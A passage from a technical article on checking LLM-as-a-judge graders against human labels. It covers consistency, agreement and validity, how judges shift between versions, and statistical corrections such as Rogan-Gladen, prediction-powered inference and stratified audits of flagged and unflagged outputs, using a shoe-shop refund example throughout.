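| Judge B | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

With forced choices, Judge B matches the annotators perfectly and Judge A is 15 points too high, even though Judge A's assessment of the message is identical to the annotators'. If the company wants to block any message that at least half of people could reasonably call harassment, it would block this one based on the annotators' or Judge A's assessment but allow it based on Judge B's, so the usual test of agreement on forced choices would have selected the wrong judge.

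Guerdan and colleagues prove that annotators' original opinions can't be recovered from forced choices alone unless the task tells people what to do when several labels fit. For example, 35 votes for "harassment" could come from 35 people who are certain, or from 20 who are certain and half of 30 who are guessing.

The researchers then tested nine commercial models on eleven labelling tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement, where graders must pick a single label, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with the researchers' method, which lets graders mark every reasonable label. In an earlier version with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked seventh by forced-choice agreement.

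The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. The human labels came from existing datasets that had forced people to choose one label, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second, and they tried a range of values. The judges actually answered both kinds of question, those that forced a single label and those that allowed more than one, and they varied widely in how they resolved doubt.

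The simplest remedy is to complete the rubric. The company could tell graders to flag a message if any reasonable reading is abusive, or add a "depends on context" label and say when to use it. If it already has thousands of forced-choice labels, it can ask people to label a small sample twice, choosing one label the first time and every reasonable label the second. In the experiments, about 100 such items worked almost as well as collecting every reasonable label for the whole set.

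### Biases that people and judges share

Language-model judges can differ from people in strictness, just as two annotators can differ from each other. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a Rasch model to a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. They gave nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 70 of the comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. In a wider group of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to call comments hateful less readily.

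Strictness also depended on the question. The models applied the general label "hate speech" broadly but said less often than expected that a comment dehumanised people or called for genocide, apparently because they read those questions literally. Their strictness varied with the group a comment targeted too. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from what the model's overall strictness would predict. For example, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily. People wrote these comments, so the results may not apply to chatbot replies. The median person is also not necessarily right about what counts as hateful.

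Unlike language-model judges, human annotators can get tired or rush to earn more, but they have no outputs of their own in the comparison to favour. Wu and Aji found that the order of answers can affect both. Both also favoured longer answers in 2023, but the 2026 judges in the previous section penalised padding. If annotators still reward padding, they will now disagree with the judges about long answers, and the company will notice the disagreement.

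Biases are harder to notice when human annotators and model judges share them. *Auditing the Judge* looks for judges' biases in the cases where judges and people disagree, so it would probably miss a preference common to both. An ordinary comparison with human labels has the same weakness.

Suppose the shoe shop tests its judge on 200 replies that all misstate the refund policy, half in a confident tone and half in a hesitant one. The staff and the judge both flag every hesitant reply but only 50 of the confident ones, and they pick the same 50, so they agree on all 200 replies. The judge has a sensitivity of 100% when measured against the staff's labels, even though it missed a quarter of the errors. A better judge that caught 40 more of the confident errors would appear to have raised 40 false alarms.

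The shop could test for this problem by taking correct replies, changing the deadline in each, and writing a confident and a hesitant version of each altered reply. It would know that all of these replies were wrong, so it could check whether its staff, its language-model judge or both were influenced by the tone.

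## Checking a grader: agreement, consistency and validity

A company that has tested its graders for known biases still has to decide whether to trust their labels. People check three different properties, often calling all of them "reliability". Consistency means a grader gives the same output the same label each time. Agreement means two graders give the same output the same label. Validity means the labels are right. For example, the replies marked "policy misstated" do misstate the policy, and the others don't.

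Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure because it takes only a second run, and validity is the hardest because someone has to know the right answer. Neither consistency nor agreement shows that a grader is valid. A judge that passed every reply would be perfectly consistent and, when failures are rare, would agree with people almost all the time. Two graders that both favor a confident tone can agree on every reply and miss the same errors.

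Inconsistency does limit how often a judge can be right. If a judge gives the same yes-or-no label on two separate runs a share s of the time, then

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

A judge that gives the same verdict 82% of the time when it regrades an output can be right at most 90% of the time. Even if its verdicts never changed, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

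### Consistent judges that are often wrong

Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their judges on the same pairs three to five times, with caching turned off so the software couldn't return a stored verdict. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of labels. The table compares the results for six judges on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer.

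| Judge | Consistency between runs (alpha) | Agreement with the correct labels (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 0.283 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.878 | 0.715 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally consistent, but by this group's standards Qwen is barely better than chance at finding the correct answer. Qwen is also one of two judges that combined high consistency with strong position bias. Minimax M2.7 changes its verdict more often than most of the 17, but its kappa is the fifth highest of all 21 judges.

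Consistency also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 and as little as 70% at 1. A company should therefore measure consistency at the temperature it uses in production. Lowering the temperature makes a judge more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

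### How 84.9% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.511

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa was 0.511. All 21 judges had gaps of 34 to 41 points between the two measures. Norman and colleagues attribute the gaps to chance agreement, but chance explains only about half of the gap, since the two figures appear to cover different pairs.

The 84.9% leaves out every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't state which pairs the kappa covers, but it describes MT-Bench as having three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie) and puts chance agreement at about one third. That implies that the kappa includes the ties. Working backwards from the kappa formula gives the agreement on all pairs:

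agreement = 1/3 + 0.511 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.674

Putting the ties back therefore lowers agreement from 84.9% to about 67%, and correcting for chance then lowers it to a kappa of 0.51. If the correction for chance were the only difference, kappa would be about 0.77.

Two other results fit this explanation. In the original MT-Bench study, including ties cut GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%, almost the same drop. On RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.898. Correcting 95.6% for the 50% agreement expected by chance gives 0.91, so chance explains nearly all of the gap between agreement and kappa when there are no human ties.

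Before comparing judges' figures from different studies, a company should check how each study treated ties. It also shouldn't count every missed tie as a mistake. A judge that picks a winner where people saw a tie may be choosing at random, or it may have detected a small difference that they ignored.

When most outputs are good, a lenient judge can get high agreement even if it misses most of the bad ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B passed every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and passed 74.4% of the sound ones.

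Suppose nine in ten proposals are sound. The lenient version would agree with the experts on 90.5% of proposals and the aggressive one on 72.5%, even though the lenient version misses about 19 of every 20 bad proposals. Kappa reverses the order, at 0.09 for the lenient version and 0.16 for the aggressive one, though both values are low. To decide how many good proposals it would reject to catch more of the bad ones, the company needs sensitivity and specificity separately, because kappa doesn't show that tradeoff.

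### The alternative annotator test

Nobody has established what level of agreement is good enough to let a judge replace a person. Calderon and colleagues avoid a fixed pass mark by comparing the judge with the people it would replace. Their test asks whether the judge matches the other annotators about as well as one of their own colleagues does. It works as follows:

1. At least three annotators and the judge label the same 50 to 100 outputs.
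2. The tester leaves out one annotator. For each output, the tester checks whether that annotator's label or the judge's label is closer to the labels of the remaining annotators. If they are equally close, both get credit.
3. The tester calculates the share of outputs on which the judge got credit and the share on which the annotator did.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance from the annotator's share, because a judge is cheaper and faster, and runs a statistical test of whether the judge's share is higher than the result.
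5. The tester repeats this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge is closer on 10 of 100 replies, the left-out annotator is closer on 10, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so each scores 90%. With a ten-point allowance, the judge has to beat 80%, and it does so by more than chance would easily explain. If the judge had been closer on 8 replies and the annotator on 12, they would have scored 88% and 92%. The judge would still be six points above its target of 82%, but 100 replies would be too few to rule out luck.

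The judge's share, averaged over all the annotators, is the probability that the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's. This average can show that a judge predicts the consensus better than the annotators do, whereas ordinary agreement uses the human labels as the upper limit.

The basic version of the test is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 replies are bad, the annotator catches both but raises 2 false alarms, and the judge never flags anything. The annotator is closer on the 2 bad replies, the judge is closer on the 2 false alarms, and they tie on the other 96. Each gets credit for ties, so both score 98% and the judge would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for imbalanced labels. A company should also include many known failures in the sample.

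Even with a better sample, the test still measures agreement, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score well, and one that catches an error they all miss will lose credit for it. Another variant compares the judge with a single expert, which helps if the expert is more accurate than the annotators.

### OpenAI's factuality judge

OpenAI has argued that one of its judges disagreed with people partly because the judge was right. The judge, which could search the web, checked replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic for major and minor factual errors. Using this judge, OpenAI reported that the share of factual claims containing errors was 26% lower in GPT-5's main model than in GPT-4o, and 65% lower in GPT-5 Thinking than in o3.

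The judge's 75% agreement with human checkers, mentioned earlier, is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't report how many claims each marked as wrong. If the judge marked 25% of claims as wrong and the checkers marked 20%, kappa would be 0.29. If each marked half as wrong, it would be 0.50.

OpenAI's conclusion that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did is plausible, because checking facts is tedious, people miss errors in confident text, and a judge with a search tool can look up every claim. But OpenAI doesn't report whether the staff who inspected the disagreements knew which label came from the judge. If they did, and saw a neat explanation with sources from the judge but only a label from the person, they could easily have sided with the judge too often.

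The human checkers also assessed only claims that the judge had extracted. If the judge skipped a sentence containing an error, nobody checked that sentence and the error didn't count against the judge. The comparison therefore measures how well the judge assesses claims, but not how well it extracts them.

Blind adjudication could establish whether the judge catches more errors than the people do. The adjudicators would need to come from outside the team that built the judge, work separately, and use the same sources. They would see each claim without either label and record a verdict before reading anyone's reasons. The sample would need to include disagreements in both directions, mixed with claims on which the judge and the people agreed. For some replies, people would also make their own list of the claims, to find any the judge skipped.

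Imagine that the judge and the people have labelled 1,000 claims as follows, which gives 75% agreement.

| | Claims | Real errors according to the adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Both marked wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Only the judge marked wrong | 150 | 90 |
| Only the people marked wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Neither marked wrong | 650 | 32 |

The judge found 190 real errors and the people found 140, with 60 false alarms each, so the judge did better. But if the adjudicators had reviewed only the 150 claims that the judge alone marked wrong, they would have found 90 errors that people missed and none of the 40 that the judge missed. Almost any judge would look good in such a review. If they had reviewed all the disagreements but none of the agreements, they would have put the judge's sensitivity at 83%. Counting the 32 errors that both sides missed lowers it to 73%.

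Experts' answer keys can be wrong too. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems on which GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Physicists can settle such disputes by redoing the calculation, but adjudicators checking a claim from a chat may have only conflicting web pages, so they also need a label for claims they can't resolve.

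### Good on one task, near chance on another

A judge that passes its checks on one kind of task may fail on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which measures people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on both benchmarks and on RewardBench. These changes in rank partly overstate the differences between judges, because their kappas on MT-Bench were so close together that a tiny difference could move a judge several places.

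The contrast is sharper on tasks where nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, and the worst matched about 41%. The estimate for human researchers was 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the labels on JudgeBench but, like many of the models tested, did no better than chance on *TASTE*.

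Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before any discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

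The 77% therefore describes how well people agree on clear cases. It is also approximate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, and Baig and colleagues had to compare scores from two different people, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The benchmark is so small that each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 is therefore only narrowly above chance, and most of the models can't be ranked against each other. The gap between the best model and the people is harder to dismiss, particularly since the filtering favoured pairs with an obvious winner.

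Part of the models' failure came from applying the wrong criterion. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. People and models had the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models focused on that anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, where guessing would get about half right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

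Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance at judging quality, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A company therefore can't assume that a generally capable model will be a good judge.

The highest agreement a judge can reach with people also depends on how well people agree with one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares judges with human annotators on two sets of labels. On PandaLM, a broad collection of pairwise comparisons, the best judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.753, while people agreed with one another at 0.920. On a set of technical questions, the best judge's kappa was 0.620 and the kappa between people was 0.562. The second result is more impressive despite the judge's lower kappa, because the judge agreed with people slightly better than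 they agreed with one another.

### When the judge changes

A measured failure rate can change when a company switches judges, even if the assistant's replies stay the same. Suppose 2% of the shoe shop's replies misstate the refund policy, and neither judge raises false alarms. If the old judge catches 80% of the errors and the new one catches 95%, the measured rate rises from 1.6% to 1.9%, and the assistant appears to have got worse. The shop could find the cause by running the new judge on last month's replies. If the rate for those replies also rises to 1.9%, the assistant hasn't changed.

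When Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5 with later models on difficult prompts, they recomputed GPT-5's failure rates because OpenAI had changed its judges since publishing the original system card. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken a change in grading for a change in safety. A company can recompute rates only if it has kept the old outputs or can still run the old model.

Upgrading a judge model doesn't always make it more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang tested upgrades within two model lines on four sets of labels. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 4-billion version clearly helped on two of the four sets, raising accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs. None of the upgrades between successive MiniMax releases made a statistically significant difference. On the set of technical questions, the largest Qwen3 model matched the labels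 less often than the smallest, though the sample was so small that this could be chance.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared the individual scores that old and new versions of three judges gave the same machine learning research proposals. The shifts in the table are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs with tied scores |
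|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, possibly chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Two random selections of 30% of the proposals would differ by about 70%, so a change of 59% means the old and new selections had little in common.

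Someone who read only the judge's explanations would probably not have noticed that its scoring had failed. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old version did. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the same judge could still tell good work from bad when it scored code reviews. A company therefore has to test a new judge on its own task with its own prompt.

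Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls to the judge before switching, using outputs whose quality is already known. The right response depends on what has changed:

- If the scores bunch on one value, the company shouldn't use the new judge for that task.
- If the order of the outputs changes by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, the company should rescore old outputs with the new judge before comparing them with new ones.
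- If only the average moves, the company can convert old scores to the new scale.

Converting scores may be of limited use. Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen upgrade as mainly a shift in the average, yet 37% of the top proposals changed. Across the upgrades they examined, a single conversion could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. They settled the check's thresholds after seeing much of the data, although the thresholds gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of judges. Rescoring old outputs is safer when the company can afford it.

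Labels can also change when a company keeps the same judge. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it. The company can detect this by running the judge on the same small set of stored replies every week.

### A validation protocol

Norman and colleagues propose five minimum checks before a company uses a judge. The company should report kappa alongside raw agreement, show the judge each pair of outputs in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If the judge's consistency is above 0.95, the company should also confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

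Google published similar guidance in October 2026. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes its three parts: checking whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, measuring the judge's agreement with human experts with a correction for chance, and using several judges.

These checks can expose a bad judge, but they don't show how many of a company's own failures a judge would catch. Public benchmarks don't cover the shoe shop's refund policy, and comparing several judges can't reveal an error that they all make. The shop would need to build its own test, which could work as follows:

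1. **Define the label.** A reply misstates the policy if a customer who relied on it would be misled about a refund, given the written policy and the order record. The shop settles borderline cases, such as a correct rule applied to a lost parcel, before anyone labels anything.
2. **Collect the replies.** The test needs 1,000 random recent replies and 300 known failures. Some failures can come from complaints, and the shop can create others by changing the deadline in a correct reply. Whoever writes the judge's prompt may see 100 of the failures, but the other 200 stay hidden until the final test.
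3. **Label them independently.** Two employees label every reply with the order record open, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which replies are known failures. A third settles disagreements without knowing who gave which label, and rechecks a random sample of the replies on which everyone agreed.
4. **Repeat the judge's run.** The judge labels everything three times with the settings it will have in production and caching turned off.
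5. **Change what shouldn't matter.** The judge labels some replies again in a different layout and tone, with the same facts. If it compares pairs, it sees them in both orders.
6. **Measure misses and false alarms separately.** If the judge catches 170 of the 200 hidden failures, its sensitivity is 85%, with a margin of error from about 79% to 89%. The random replies give its specificity. The shop should set the pass marks beforehand and calculate the same figures for each employee, using the created failures to find errors that both people and the judge miss.
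7. **Keep the records.** The shop stores the model version, the prompt and the judge's full reply, and counts the replies that its software couldn't read. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, the software treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for the first answer. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much this had affected the results.
8. **Test again after changes.** A new judge, prompt, refund policy or assistant calls for another test. When the shop replaces the judge, both versions should label the same month of replies before the old one is retired.

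At two minutes a reply, the two employees would need about 87 hours in total for each of them to label all 1,300, plus time for the third person's reviews. They could reuse most of that work for a new judge, since the labels remain usable until the refund policy changes. A new assistant needs a fresh sample of replies, because it may make mistakes that the old one never made.

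## Correcting a measured failure rate for grader error

A company that knows how often its judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms can calculate the true failure rate from the share of outputs flagged. When failures are rare, though, tiny differences in the false-alarm rate change the result substantially, and measuring that rate precisely enough can take more human labels than having people measure the failure rate directly.

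### Subtracting the false alarms

Suppose 100 of the shoe shop's 100,000 replies misstate the refund policy, and its judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. The judge flags 90 of the failures. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 good replies, which adds about 500 false alarms. With about 590 flags in total, the measured failure rate is about 0.59%, while the true rate is 0.1%.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, published a correction for the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. It starts from the formula used earlier for the rate that a judge reports:

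flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, that is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If the shop instead believes that the specificity is 99.6%, the same 590 flags give an estimate of 0.001895 / 0.896, or 0.21%. If it believes the specificity is 99.4%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has this much effect because it amounts to 100 replies in 100,000, as many as there are real failures. Sensitivity matters much less. If the shop put it at 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only to 0.11%.

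This formula can produce impossible rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that models recommended were in a catalogue, and corrected its rates with the formula. For one catalogue, MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### What the correction costs in human labels

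The validation test in the previous section included 1,000 random replies. A judge with a specificity of 99.5% would raise about five false alarms among them. If it raised four, the shop would estimate a specificity of 99.6% and report a corrected failure rate twice the true one. The 95% margin on the corrected rate would be about half a percentage point either way, which is too wide to measure a rate of 0.1%.

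Lee and colleagues give a formula for this uncertainty. If the judge labels so many outputs that the flagged rate itself is almost exact, then

variance = [(1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / good + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / bad] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad outputs that people have labelled. To pin the 0.1% rate down to within 0.05 points, the shop would have to know the specificity to within about 0.045 points. That takes about 96,000 human labels, all but 400 or so of them on good replies.

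Without the judge, people could get the same precision by labelling about 15,000 random replies and counting the failures. So in this example, using the judge requires six times as many human labels.

The correction works better when failures are more common. If 2% of replies were bad, 1,000 random replies and 200 known failures would put the corrected rate within about 0.5 points of the truth, compared with 0.9 points if people counted the failures in the same 1,000 replies. Roughly speaking, the correction reduces the number of labels needed only if the judge's false alarms are rarer than real failures.

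Few judges in published tests have been accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met this standard for estimating win rates, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On the easier AlpacaEval comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to reduce the number of human labels needed. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 85% when half of the outputs are bad, and above 99% when 1% are.

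Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested 56 pairings of a judge with a graded model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Correcting for the judge's errors took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only six pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers, 84% of its verdicts were right, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. The comparison also favored the judges, because it left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test them on.

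### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a method that doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity at all. The judge labels everything, people label a random subset, and the average difference between the two on that subset corrects the judge's total:

estimate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate on the subset − judge's rate on the subset)

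Suppose the shop wants to know how many replies are unhelpful, which is a much more common fault. The judge flags 12% of 20,000 replies. People label a random sample of 500 and flag 50 (10%). The judge flags 65 of the same 500 (13%): 45 that people also flagged and 20 that they didn't. The corrected estimate is 12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%. It is lower than the 10% that people found because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all 20,000 replies, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more than its share of unhelpful replies.

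The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / subset size + variance of the judge's labels / number of all outputs)

which comes to 2.0 points here, compared with 2.6 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching it without the judge would take about 870 labels instead of 500.

When the judge labels far more outputs than people do, prediction-powered inference saves human labels if the differences between the judge's and people's labels vary less than the human labels. For an uncommon failure, this means the judge and people must disagree on fewer outputs than people flag. In this example, they disagreed on 25 replies and people flagged 50, so the judge helped. In the refund example, they would disagree on about 510 replies in 100,000 (10 misses and 500 false alarms) when only 100 are bad. The method would then need about five times as many human labels as estimating the rate from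 human labels alone.

A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human rate on the subset + weight × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the subset)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the refund example is about 0.15. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. The table applies the paper's formulas to the refund example.

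| Method | Human labels for a margin of 0.05 points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | About 96,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | About 78,000 |
| People alone | About 15,000 |
| PPI++ | About 13,000 |

Even the best of these saves only 14% of the human work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many outputs the judge labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A company whose assistant already runs on one of the best models may have no judge that is clearly better. The limit may not apply to the shop's judge if it reads the order record and the assistant often doesn't, because that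 could make it more accurate than the assistant.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs separately

The methods in the table leave it to chance whether people see any failures. A company can do much better by using the judge's flags to choose which outputs people read.

In the refund example, people could read all 590 flagged replies and find the 90 real failures. This removes the false alarms without an estimate of the judge's specificity. The judge also missed ten failures among the 99,410 replies it passed. If people read 6,000 of those replies at random, they have a slightly better than even chance of finding no failures. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than about 3 in 6,000, or 0.05%. The true rate is then between 0.09% and 0.14%. The whole process takes about 6,600 labels.

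The "3" comes from a standard rule that if an event doesn't occur in n random trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Reading only 300 outputs and finding no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1%, ten times the failure rate in this example.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on correcting model-made labels in statistical studies, also recommends auditing both groups and focusing the reading of unflagged replies where missed cases are likely. The shop can do this easily because a reply can hardly misstate the refund policy without mentioning refunds. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 replies mention them, people need to read about 600 of the unflagged ones instead of 6,000, and the audit shrinks to about 1,200 labels.

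As with the oversampling described earlier, the shop has to weight each group's results by the group's size. The best way to divide the labels depends on the groups. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 labels. With the same number of labels in every confidence band, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. With labels in proportion to each band's size, the error fell to 2.5 points, slightly below the 2.8 points expected from a plain random sample. The model's confidence was often misplaced, but this didn't bias the estimate because confidence was used only to group the answers.

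The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 that divides labels among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by how much the labels within it vary. In the refund example, flagged replies are only 0.6% of the traffic but would get about 18% of the labels. Dividing labels by group size alone would be wasteful when failures are rare, because almost all the labels would go to unflagged replies. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a version of Neyman's rule to decide which labels experts should check next.

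If a company changes its labeling plan partway through, it needs to calculate the margin of error differently. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes that earlier labels don't influence which items people label next. A team breaks that assumption if it finds two bad replies about boots and then decides to label more replies about boots.

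For failures much rarer than these, researchers are developing ways to make a model fail more often and then correct for the increase. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 1,024 labelled responses. With the same number of labels, ordinary sampling found no failures in most of its test cases. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep generating from the partial replies that seem most likely to end in failure. Both methods have a model write new replies to chosen prompts, so they measure how it behaves on those prompts, not how often real users receive a bad answer.

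### Error rates that do not carry over

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge makes errors on live traffic at the same rates as on the gold set. Suppose the shop created its known failures by changing the deadline in correct replies, and the judge caught 90% of them. If real failures are subtler and the judge catches only 60%, the corrected rate will be 0.07% instead of the true 0.1%, and the shop could not detect the mistake from the calculation.

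Researchers sometimes have to make this assumption without being able to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On the gold set, the judge had a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94, but the set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments. The study applied the same error rates to those pairs and describes this as plausible but untested.

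The main advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that the share of failures in the gold set doesn't have to match live traffic, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of positive cases in the gold set from 30% to 70% while about 51% of the test cases were positive. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average. The paper's own method, which converts the judge's scores directly into expected human labels, was off by 14 points at each extreme, although it needed fewer labels when the two sets matched.

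The same mismatch can also bias prediction-powered inference, so the shop can't mix its 300 collected failures into the random subset used for that method. It can still use them to estimate sensitivity.

Comparing two assistants also requires assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both. They may differ, for example because of family preference. Suppose the old and new assistants each misstate the policy in 0.1% of replies, but the judge's specificity is 99.5% for the old one and 99.4% for the new one. If the shop corrects both using 99.5%, the new assistant will appear to fail about twice as often.

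Fiedler's example of a correction that reversed a ranking comes from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. It appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, and 33 points less accurate (95% confidence interval 19 to 49) after both models' scores were corrected with shared error rates. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by the amount above 1, so when that amount is small, it greatly magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's own.

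Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which used human labels for both models, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when they are low or clearly differ between models. Passing that check isn't enough when two models perform almost equally. On maths questions, the difference in judge quality could have been chance, yet the shared correction found a gap of 9 points between two models that were almost exactly tied.

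### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, so errors in those labels also make the corrected rate wrong. If human graders miss a fifth of failures and never raise a false alarm, even a perfectly executed audit will report a true failure rate of 0.1% as 0.08%.

False alarms by human graders distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are real failures, even a very careful annotator who wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 would add about 100 false failures and double the measured rate. The problem is worst among outputs the model judge did not flag, where each apparent failure in a sample of 6,000 represents about 17 in the traffic. Several people should therefore check any failure found in this sample before the company counts it.

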